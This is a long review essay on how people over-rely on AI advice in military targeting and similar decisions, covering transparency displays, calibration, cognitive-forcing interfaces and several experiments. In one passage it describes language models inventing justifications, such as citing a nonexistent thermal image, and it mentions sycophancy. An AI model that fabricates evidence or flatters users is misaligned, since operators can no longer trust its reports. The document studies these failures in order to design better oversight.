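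A confidence score estimates how likely the software is to be right about one case, while a reliability figure reports how often it has been right in the past. A confidence score of 84% is meaningful only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about 84 of every 100 labels with that score are right. The operator also needs to know what score is high enough to accept a label. If accepting a wrong label is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even point is 10/11, or about 91%, so a score of 84% is a reason to look again. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the break-even point is 50%, and 84% is well above it.

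### The transparency model, level by level

Much of the military research on these displays uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based partly on an older account of situation awareness. In that account, a person notices what is around them, understands what it means and anticipates what comes next. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model lists what an operator needs to know about the software in order to do the same:

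- **Level 1** covers what the software is trying to do, its current state and the action it proposes. A planner might draw its proposed route on a map as a dashed line.
- **Level 2** covers why it proposes that action, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered. One suggested display enlarges the icons of vehicles that can arrive soonest and fades those that lack the right equipment, so the operator can see why the planner passed over the nearest one.
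- **Level 3** covers what the software expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time could decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without seeing the reasons. They also stress that transparency should lower an operator's trust when it reveals that the software is unreliable.

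All three levels of the model describe the software, and none covers the raw evidence about the target. An operator could therefore understand the software's aim, reasoning and forecast perfectly and still wrongly put the lorry on the target list. This makes the model a better guide to supervising a planner than to checking an identification.

### Planning for several unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people who directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

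The first display showed only the plans. The second added the software's reasoning, in a text box and in a wheel diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also marked uncertainties, using see-through wedges and icons, and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports results separately for right and wrong advice. Participants accepted the right plan about 76% of the time with the first display, 87% with reasons and 89% with uncertainty as well. They rejected the wrong plan 55%, 67% and 81% of the time. Reasons helped with both kinds of advice, while uncertainty information helped mainly with wrong advice. Participants also got better at telling right plans from wrong ones, with a d' of about 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 across the three displays,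 while their response bias (c) changed little.

Neither decision time nor workload rose. This is surprising because the fuller displays had more to read, and Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to increase workload.

But two features of the experiment favoured explanations. The software was wrong in 37.5% of missions, so participants had good cause to keep checking it. The displayed reasons were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A participant could see that the software had weighed speed and coverage, remember that the commander cared about something else, and choose Plan B.

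The other experiments in Bhaskara's review give less support for adding more information to the display. In one, participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot best when the display showed its reasons and predicted outcomes, but the advantage over simpler displays disappeared when the researchers added uncertainty. In another, people planning a route used more fuel when the display included predictions than when it gave reasons alone. The studies also defined the highest level of transparency differently, some by adding predictions and others by adding uncertainty, so "more transparency" does not refer to a single design that a military could copy.

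### How reliable is a silent transponder?

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied an aid for infantry in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken, so the soldier must decide how much weight to give the lack of a reply.

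The answer depends on more than the device. If f is the share of people in the area who are friendly and m is the share of friendly soldiers whose equipment fails to reply, and nobody else ever replies, then:

chance that a silent target is friendly = fm ÷ (fm + 1 − f)

Suppose one friendly soldier in five fails to reply. A target that does not reply then has a 17% chance of being a friend where half the people around are friendly, and a 44% chance where 80% are, even with the same equipment. A reliability figure from one place can therefore mislead a patrol in another.

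Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the experiments for Canada's defence research agency. Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability. They relied on it more when they trusted it more, but their trust often did not match its accuracy. When the researchers told them the true reliability, both trust and reliance became more appropriate. The researchers judged this by comparing each participant's readiness to shoot with the ideal level, calculated from the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome.

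A follow-up experiment compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when its identification and reliability appeared in a single display than when the two were separate. A graphic that faded as reliability fell also made them better at telling friend from enemy. Placement could matter as much as content, because a soldier who has to look elsewhere for a warning may not look at all.

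Chen and colleagues describe a later experiment by Rovira and others in which each source of information had its own reliability rating. Green marked a fully reliable source, yellow a partly reliable one and red a poor one. The ratings reflected factors such as weather and the age of the data. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had these ratings. A red mark on one source shows the operator which part of the advice to doubt, which an overall percentage does not.

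In the laboratory, the researchers set the aid's true reliability, but a fielded system's reliability figure comes from earlier tests, perhaps on different terrain against an enemy who has since changed tactics. The operator has no way to check that figure. This matters because the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser that the researchers had described, without justification, as extensively tested.

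### Confidence figures and uncertainty

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared confidence information with the kind of transparency that Mercado and colleagues tested. Participants agreed or disagreed with software's advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. More transparency made their decisions more accurate, but showing the software's confidence in its advice did not.

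A likely reason is that a score doesn't show the operator what might be wrong. Someone who sees 60% beside "rocket launcher" knows to be careful, but still has to find the doubtful feature in the image. The score also comes from the same software as the label, so it can be wrong too. A classifier that was not trained on images of loaded timber lorries may label one a "rocket launcher" with 97% confidence, which gives the operator less reason to check the image.

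People also misread probabilities. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it means mistakes fall from five in 100 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues found the research on displaying uncertainty far from clear, but their general advice was to use ranges or graphics instead of single percentages and to train people to interpret extreme values.

They also recommend that military displays give the chance of mission success, because people take more risks when they see the same choice as a loss. That advice suits route planning better than strikes. For a strike, "90% chance of success" may mean only that the shells will probably hit the vehicle. The figure doesn't account for who else might be there or whether the vehicle is a launcher.

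### When an explanation helps an operator catch an error

The main argument for explanations is that the operator can check them. If the software displays "parallel tubes" as its reason and the image shows logs, the mistake is obvious. The argument against them is that they also encourage the operator to accept the advice, and a busy operator who sees a plausible reason may stop checking the image.

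*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people comply with automation, cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that transparency can make people more willing to agree with advice.

Which effect wins depends largely on whether the explanation makes checking cheaper than accepting. Accepting at once costs nothing now but risks a mistake. Checking takes time and effort, and may still miss the error. Leaving aside checks that lead someone to reject good advice, it pays to check when:

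k < p × q × L

Here k is the effort of checking, p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check will reveal the error, and L is the loss from accepting wrong advice. Suppose a wrong strike loses 100 points, the operator thinks there is a 10% chance of error, and a check would catch 80% of errors. Checking is worth up to 8 points of effort. If finding the right moment in the drone video takes 12, the operator will accept the advice without checking.

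An explanation that names the load bed and opens the right frame might cut the points lost by checking by three quarters, to 3, which makes checking worthwhile. But if the same explanation is so convincing that it cuts the operator's estimate of the chance of error by four fifths, to 2%, checking is worth only 1.6 points. The operator then accepts the lorry as a launcher even though the proof is one click away.

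*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments. In the first, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages. Software called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and how old the report behind it was, such as four hours.

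Participants accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations when given no reasons, and 1.14 when given reasons. The reasons were easy to check because each contained a specific claim that participants could compare with messages in which a commander confirmed or denied activity along the route. The simulation also paused while they chose, so checking did not delay the convoy.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain, raising the average to 2.65. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. A participant who learns that the fog report is four hours old must work out, with little information, whether the fog has lifted. The uncertainty notes in Mercado and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect, perhaps because they identified the factor in doubt and what it might affect, which operators must work out for themselves when given only an age or a percentage.

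In the second experiment, the map showed events on both the current and proposed routes. Giving reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. This fits the condition above, since a stated reason saves people little work when they can already see the evidence.

The first experiment also provides weak evidence of the persuasive effect. People who accepted wrong advice took an average of 8.0 seconds when it came without a reason and 6.1 seconds when it came with one. A few participants may have relied on the reason instead of checking the advice. But only 11 people in the group with reasons accepted any wrong advice, so the difference could easily be due to the particular people involved.

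Telling people to check automated advice seems to help less than making the advice easier to check. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used a similar vehicle-management task and added a message for participants whose trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and examine the display carefully. The message did not improve accuracy, but a more transparent display improved both accuracy and decision times and reduced perceived workload.

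### Why acceptance rates cannot settle the argument

The two experiments with unmanned vehicles show the problem with judging an explanation by whether operators accept more of the software's advice. The table combines their published results with the share of advice that was wrong in each. The figures for Wright and colleagues come from their first experiment.

| Display | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
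|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: plans only | 45% | 64% | 68% |
| With reasons | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 19% | 63% | 86% |
| Wright and colleagues: recommendation only | 54% | 81% | 78% |
| With reasons | 19% | 67% | 87% |
| With reasons and age of report | 44% | 78% | 82% |

In the first experiment, overall acceptance barely changed, while the rate of correct decisions rose by 18 percentage points. In the second, the best display had the lowest acceptance. Choosing the display that operators agreed with most often would have meant choosing the bare recommendation, which produced the most mistakes.

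Higher acceptance can also be an improvement if operators had been rejecting sound advice. The explanation result in the Israeli replica study could therefore mean either that operators exercised better judgement or that they were easier to persuade.

Lower acceptance of AI advice does not necessarily mean less over-reliance. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 people recruited online decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw evidence about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. They changed their decision to match the AI's less often than those who had not seen the evidence, and the researchers concluded that the evidence reduced over-reliance. But the AI was always right, so there was no wrong advice to accept, and every change towards its answer was an improvement. The better-supported finding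 is that people who saw the evidence agreed with the AI more often before they knew its answer, which means that their own judgement had improved.

A fair test needs wrong advice with explanations as good as those for right advice. It also helps to have a control group that receives an explanation of the same length but with nothing to check, such as "This assessment combines multiple sensor inputs and validated models." If the control explanation raises acceptance of wrong advice as much as the real one does, the real one is persuading operators rather than helping them catch errors.

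Results from experiments outside the military are also mixed. In the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions intended to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, who may not know what to look for even when an explanation points to it. Raees and Papangelis also cite a review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which lists expertise, knowledge of AI and explanations as influences on reliance. An explanation that mentions launch tubes is useful to an analyst who knows what launch tubes look like, but it may just sound expert to anyone else.

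### Explanations from language models

Language models make the problem harder because they can invent justifications. Participants in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues only had to judge whether accurate reasons were good enough. A language model might support its launcher label by writing that the thermal image shows recently fired tubes, even though the drone took no thermal image. The operator would have to find out whether the evidence exists before judging whether it is good enough. The explanation would make the advice harder to check but seem better founded, which is the worst combination in the formula above.

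*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a link between using an AI's explanations and relying on the AI. This does not prove that the explanations persuaded anyone, since the people who chose to read them may have already trusted the AI.

Designers could link every factual claim in an explanation to the image, intercept or report that supports it, and mark any claim that has no source. Operators could then easily spot an invented thermal image, but they would still have to look at real images to check that the model had described them correctly.

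To measure how much links to source evidence help, a testbed could plant two kinds of wrong label. The first kind comes with an explanation that accurately describes weak evidence, such as a single blurred frame. The second comes with an explanation that cites nonexistent evidence or misdescribes real evidence. If links reduce acceptance of the first kind but not the second, operators are reading the explanations without opening the sources.

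## Interfaces that make the operator judge before accepting

A display that links every claim to its source helps only operators who open the links. Cognitive forcing addresses this by requiring operators to think about a claim before accepting it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a professional's quick first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* because they doubted that people weigh each recommendation separately. In their account, people decide whether to follow an AI's advice based on a general impression of its competence.

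### What the operator sees, does and can skip

The table applies seven designs to the clip of a timber lorry that the software has labelled "rocket launcher".

| Design | What appears | What the operator must do | What the operator can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The clip alone, then the label | Answer "launcher" or "not a launcher" before the label appears | Thinking, since any answer reveals the label |
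| Delayed advice | The clip and a waiting message, then the label | Wait, for example 30 seconds | Looking at the clip during the wait |
| Advice on request | The clip and a button | Decide, with or without pressing the button | The advice itself |
| Partial explanation | The label and "identified from the load bed" | Nothing extra | Finding out what is on the load bed |
| Required reason | The label and an empty box | Enter a reason before accepting or rejecting | Giving a real one, since "agree with AI" fills the box |
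| Challenge question | The operator's own choice and a question about it | Answer, then confirm or change the choice | Reconsidering |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Signs that it is a launcher and signs that it is not | Weigh them and choose | Half of the evidence |

Showing advice only on request is a mild form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to read advice more closely when they had asked for it, but an operator who never asks will miss correct advice.

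Partial explanations depend on the operator wanting to work out the missing part. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) recalls one of his own experiments, in which people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI. If operators behave the same way, partial explanations will work least well on the blurred images where operators most need to check.

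Cornelissen, Haselager and others call a system that challenges the user's choice a reflection machine. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe it as raising counterarguments so that users reconsider their first intuition. If operators accept the label "rocket launcher", the system might prompt them to explain why the load is cold on thermal imaging. If they reject it, the system might prompt them for another explanation of the radio signal. The system has to challenge both choices, because questioning only operators who disagree with the software pressures them to conform.

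Miller's "evaluative AI" goes further and drops the recommendation. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" approach. The operator might propose that a vehicle is a launcher, and the software then shows the evidence for and against this and how the alternatives compare. Because there is no recommended label to accept, researchers cannot calculate an over-reliance rate in the usual way. The software still selects what operators see, so researchers would instead have to plant misleading evidence and check whether operators notice it.

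Fregosi and colleagues are testing a related design on medical students and clinicians. The interface presents two competing diagnoses with a persuasive case for each, generated either by one system or by two rival ones. They were still collecting data when they described the study. They acknowledge that practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the new interface, because every participant uses the ordinary one first.

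### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no earlier design made specifically to reduce over-reliance on AI and shown to do so. Their experiment, the first major test of cognitive forcing for AI advice, had 199 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the scored questions.

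Some participants had no AI. Others saw its advice and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first, waited 30 seconds, or pressed a button for the advice. These are the results for picking out the key ingredient:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
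| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing participants to judge before accepting the AI's advice cut over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But participants with no AI did far better on those questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

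Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by almost five. Participants using the forcing designs must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. If the published averages can be combined this simply, these participants were correct on about 67% of those questions, against 72% for people who saw the advice immediately.

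The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, though the groups may have been too small to show a difference. It is therefore unclear whether making people answer first has any benefit beyond making them wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mainly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted the system more caught fewer of its mistakes. This may be because effective designs annoy people, or because people who accept every recommendation find any system pleasant to use. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in willingness to use the system and in trust were not statistically significant. On five-point scales, willingness averaged 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with forcing, and trust averaged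 3.91 and 3.72.

The researchers then split participants by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who found both the right ingredient and the best substitute from 2% to 11%. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But the two groups gained almost equally on finding the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers. This second measure is closer to the task of an analyst who only has to spot a wrong label.

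### Questions about an AI's plan

A plan gives an operator more to check than a label does, and its weak point may be an assumption. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on AI-written plans with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Participants reviewed a plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps.

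Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". For a battalion's river crossing, an operator answering the assumptions question might notice that the plan assumes a bridge is intact, and one answering the what-if question might consider what the battalion would do without it.

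Ghosh and colleagues found that people who answered the assumptions question missed significantly fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than the control group. Answering both questions was no better, although participants rated that combination the most helpful. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively without adding to mental workload. The what-if question may have done poorly because nobody can name a missing step as the critical one.

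A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were less than half those in the control group, and people were more accurate on plans with errors than on plans without them. The raw results show the opposite in both cases. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted inaccurate feedback, but Ghosh and colleagues describe its outcome as accuracy. As published, the experiment does not establish that either question is better than asking no question.

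### Trials with physicians and other professionals

Physicians are a closer match for military analysts than online workers are, because they have their own expertise to compare with the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. The AI gave its opinion first to 27 of them, and the other 43 had to answer before seeing it. In both groups, the AI then compared the two opinions and commented on where they differed.

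Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answer and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor acts on, those who answered first did significantly worse, by about 9%. The AI alone averaged 87%, so the trial mostly measured the effect of good advice and was a weak test of whether answering first helps physicians catch bad advice.

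The trial also exposed a problem with decide-first interfaces that designers could easily overlook. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the conversation, and the AI appears to have anchored on them. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent opinion contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician had gone first, and in 3% of the others. An operator may take the software's agreement for confirmation when it partly reflects the operator's own answer. Having the software produce and store its answer before it receives the operator's would remedy this.

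Deciding before seeing the AI's advice looks more useful when that advice is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes an experiment in which trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. Those who judged first did better mainly when the AI's recommendation was misleading, and they were less likely to copy its mistake in either the plan or the rationale.

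Face matching is closer to the work of an image analyst. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared advice that appeared with the faces against advice provided separately. The separate designs showed potential to reduce over-reliance but made under-reliance more likely, because people rejected correct advice or never saw it. The two effects cancelled out, so overall performance did not change. This resembles the nutrition result, and the value of such a design therefore depends on which mistake does more harm.

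Another approach is to tell people which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. About half of the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This interface displays confidence but does not require users to make a judgment. Both groups consulted the AI when they chose to, so the trial does not test the effect of giving advice only on request either.

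### DARPA's programme on friction in conversation

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded an exploratory programme called *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) to slow people down when they converse with AI systems such as large language models. It aims to develop software that tracks the assumptions on each side of a conversation, works out the consequences of a proposed action, and determines when to interrupt. DARPA's sample interruptions include the question "Have you explored other options?" and a list of the AI's assumptions for the user to check.

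Several university teams have published under the programme. One award helped to fund three 2025 papers on AI partners in dialogue and group work: *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* and *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*. According to the UIUC Conversational AI Lab's *Current Projects*, a team led by the University of Illinois is developing "accountability modeling" to stop users accepting an assistant's errors. A project called BECAREFUL has produced work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user.

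*Better Slow than Sorry* (2025), also from the programme, proposes types of "positive friction" for dialogue systems. It evaluates them by user satisfaction, task success and, for an AI that acts in a physical setting, how far the friction reduced the number of actions the AI called for. The paper acknowledges that evaluating friction requires new measures. A drop in the number of actions may mean that the assistant is more efficient, but it does not show that a person caught a wrong recommendation.

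The programme's most useful finding for decision support comes from a 2024 experiment by Si, Goyal and others, which the University of Maryland lists among the papers of another FACT team. People checked factual claims, and they worked faster with explanations from a language model than with a search engine, with similar accuracy overall. But when the explanations were wrong, people trusted them so much that they did worse than the baseline. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance but did no better than showing the retrieved evidence alone, which suggests that a designer should try the simpler evidence display first.

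The same team gave AI advice to players of *Diplomacy*, a strategy game of alliances and betrayal. Over a dozen games, some of the advice helped novices compete with experienced players. Having advice could help players even when they did not follow it, a benefit that acceptance rates would not measure.

Questions from an AI also suit some tasks better than others. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) classifies AI turns in working sessions with people by type of friction. Probing questions appeared most useful when the task depended on the user's preferences, constraints or way of framing the problem, and less useful when the user needed a workable analysis quickly. These are correlations, but they suggest that such questions suit drafting a plan better than labelling a vehicle.

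### What military personnel have used

The nutrition experiment, the plan experiment, the two medical trials and the teaching experiment provide evidence on deciding first, delayed advice, advice on request and questions about plans, but all their participants were civilians.

Two of the designs resemble one used in a military study, in which West Point cadets identified aircraft with a decide-first interface. Because every cadet answered before seeing the advice, the results cannot show whether doing so protected them from wrong advice. They rarely followed wrong advice, but might have done so more often if it had appeared with the picture.

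The TADMUS display also resembles evaluative AI. Its panel showed evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, although it started from an assessment instead of leaving the officer to make one. Naval officers tested the panel only as part of a larger display, and the test included no planted errors. Neither case shows how much forcing military operators to make a judgement would change their decisions.

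### Objections to added friction

These interfaces slow the operator down. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds, and one 30-second wait would have used about a seventh of that. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added 57 seconds to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes. The added time rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the procedure.

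Some of this delay is avoidable. An operator can study a clip while the software is still processing it, and designers can reserve friction for decisions that are hard to reverse. They could also add it only when independent models disagree, much as Qazi and colleagues used other models to set their traffic light. This would miss errors that all the models share, such as mistaking a lorry for a launcher. For a ship in the Stark's position, withholding a missile warning until the operator had made a judgment could be fatal.

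People also get used to prompts. De Jong compares repeated prompts to security warnings, which users learn to dismiss automatically. He adds that someone who reflects only when prompted may lose the habit of reflecting unprompted. Varying the questions and asking them rarely should help, but the experiments on forcing are too short to show for how long. Participants in the nutrition experiment spent about 15 minutes on the study, while an analyst might see the same prompt thousands of times in a year.

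A hasty first answer can become an anchor. An operator who has committed to "not a launcher" after a glance may defend that answer against correct advice, which would explain some of the under-reliance in the face-matching study. Designers can reduce this commitment by offering "unsure" as an answer, asking for a probability instead of a label, or keeping the first answer out of the operator's record. They can also ask about the evidence before asking for a verdict.

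Experienced analysts may find these interfaces insulting. de Jong argues that withholding advice could help a novice develop independent reasoning but feel tedious to an expert who can already judge the advice critically. Adapting the interface to each person would require somebody to decide who counts as an expert. Rank and years of service are poor guides, and a score based on six planted errors is too rough to exempt anyone. It seems fairer to base the requirement on the type of decision. Pilots of every level of experience use checklists, and an army could require all operators to make their own judgement first for every strike near civilians.

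The objection with the most serious consequences is that operators will treat the prompt as a box to tick. If they must type a reason, many will type "matches AI assessment", and the log will appear to prove human judgement for every strike. Such a log is worse than an empty one because it may satisfy an inquiry. A better prompt is a question whose answer can be checked, such as whether the load is warmer or colder than the cab. Supervisors can score a sample of answers against the footage, and if a unit's answers are no better than guesses, its operators are not reflecting. Even so, an operator may answer correctly about the load and then accept the label without considering whether the answer supports it.

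### Separating reflection from delay

If a decide-first interface reduces the number of wrong labels that analysts accept, they may have thought harder, but they may also have had more time, become warier of the software in general, or stuck stubbornly to their first answer. The paper on the teaching experiment lists several such explanations, including closer attention, better memory of the case and commitment to an initial answer. A testbed can separate the main ones by varying what happens before the label appears.

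Take the image analysts again, with 30 seconds of viewing time per clip for everyone, and assign them at random to five groups:

| Group | Before the label appears | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Nothing; the label and clip appear together | Baseline |
| Blank wait | 15 seconds of empty screen | Delay alone |
| Clip first | 15 seconds of the clip, no answer required | Time with the evidence |
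| Snap answer | 3 seconds of the clip, then a required answer | Commitment to a first answer |
| Decide first | 15 seconds of the clip, with a required answer | Time with the evidence plus a judgement |

The other four groups get a 15-second pause after each clip so that all sessions are the same length. The software finalizes its label before the analyst answers.

The critical clips are pairs of a launcher and a lorry that look alike except on thermal, both labelled "rocket launcher". Other clips show launchers that the software calls lorries. The researchers compare how often each group accepts the label for the real launcher and for the lorry. These invented results show why they need both figures:

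| | Label accepted, launcher | Label accepted, lorry | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |
| New interface, if analysts only become warier | 75% | 36% | 1.03 |
| New interface, if analysts use the evidence | 90% | 36% | 1.64 |

Over-reliance falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but only the third row is evidence of reflection. In the second row, analysts are no better at telling a launcher from a lorry and reject more of the AI's suggestions, whether correct or not.

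Comparing the groups then shows what caused the rise in d'. If d' rises as much with the blank wait as with decide-first, the delay is enough and the army can drop the question. If it rises as much when analysts only see the clip first, the benefit comes from looking at the evidence without a label beside it. A larger rise in the decide-first group would show that having to answer also helps.

The snap-answer group is included to test for stubbornness. Analysts who are defending a first answer will reject the software's label about equally often whether it is right or wrong, so the researchers should separately analyze the cases where the label contradicts that answer. If the decide-first group shows the same pattern, its analysts are anchoring on their first answers rather than reflecting.

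Logged clicks on the thermal image and occasional questions asked while the screen is blank provide a further check. For the last part of the session, every group switches to the immediate interface. Analysts who have learned to check should still respond differently to the launcher and the lorry, while those who depended on the prompt should return to the baseline. Repeating the session after several weeks of daily use would test for habituation.

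If each analyst sees six critical launchers and six critical lorries, and responses correlate as in the earlier design, the experiment needs about 65 analysts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d' from 1.03 to 1.64. Five groups would need about 325 people. An army that cannot spare that many could run all five conditions with civilians, then repeat the immediate, clip-first and decide-first conditions with 195 of its own analysts.

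## Tests under time pressure and divided attention

The image analysts in these designs judge one clip at a time and have nothing else to watch. A commander in an operations room follows several screens while other people talk, and an AI adviser is one more thing to look at. An interface that encourages careful checking at a quiet desk may fail to do so in an operations room, or may make the commander miss something unrelated to the advice.

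### How an adviser competes with the task

People can read text only while looking at it. To use written advice, an operator has to notice it, read it and find what it refers to on the map. This is worthwhile if the advice saves more thinking time than it takes to use, but events on the map continue in the meantime.

This problem gets worse as events come faster, even if the advice stays the same length. Suppose a recommendation takes ten seconds to read and new threats appear at random. If threats appear every two minutes on average, there is about an 8% chance that a new one will appear while the operator is reading. If they appear every 43 seconds on average, the chance is about 21%.

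In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked the gaze of 13 people playing a rescue game. Players searched a grid of rooms for victims whose health fell with every step. In two of their three trials, they could press a key to get directions from a language model. With the model's help, they rescued more victims per step and scored more points, but did not rescue significantly more victims overall. Their gaze also shifted towards the chat window.

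The key also showed the victims' health for five seconds, which players could not otherwise see, so the gain may have come from this information rather than the directions. Oveisi and Manjunatha report that experts kept scanning the rooms to check the guidance, while novices followed it passively. But the "experts" were people who did well on two short tests of attention, not experienced rescuers, and the adviser's effect on performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

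Time pressure can also change how much people rely on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed tissue images with AI help, and their average reliance, measured by a version of the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. This increase does not by itself show that time pressure led to more mistakes. People with more clinical experience relied on the AI less.

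### A language-model assistant for guarding a site

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention it takes to use an AI adviser. The study came from CAE, a simulation company, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In CAE's constructive simulation, GESI, participants protected a secure industrial site beside a waterway with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Threats ranged from lost civilians to armed attackers. When a unit came near a threat, a text message described the threat, and the participant decided what to send next.

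The assistant consisted of three agents, all built on OpenAI models. Before the run began, the first wrote a plan for the whole scenario, drawing on the mission's goals, a list of threats and US Army manuals. Writing the plan took about two minutes, and participants never saw it. Whenever the simulation's event log changed, the second agent took about ten seconds to turn the plan into a suggested next step. The third answered typed questions.

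Ten CAE employees took part, none with military experience. Each completed four runs in a counterbalanced order, with and without the assistant at two levels of demand. Low-demand runs had five threats, one after another, over ten minutes, while high-demand runs had 14 threats that could overlap. The assistant's window stayed on screen in every run but was inactive in two, so the layout was always the same.

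| | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Gaze on the simulation | 363 s | 269 s | 386 s | 312 s |
| Gaze on event messages | 113 s | 74 s | 92 s | 65 s |
| Gaze on the assistant | – | 109 s | – | 92 s |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

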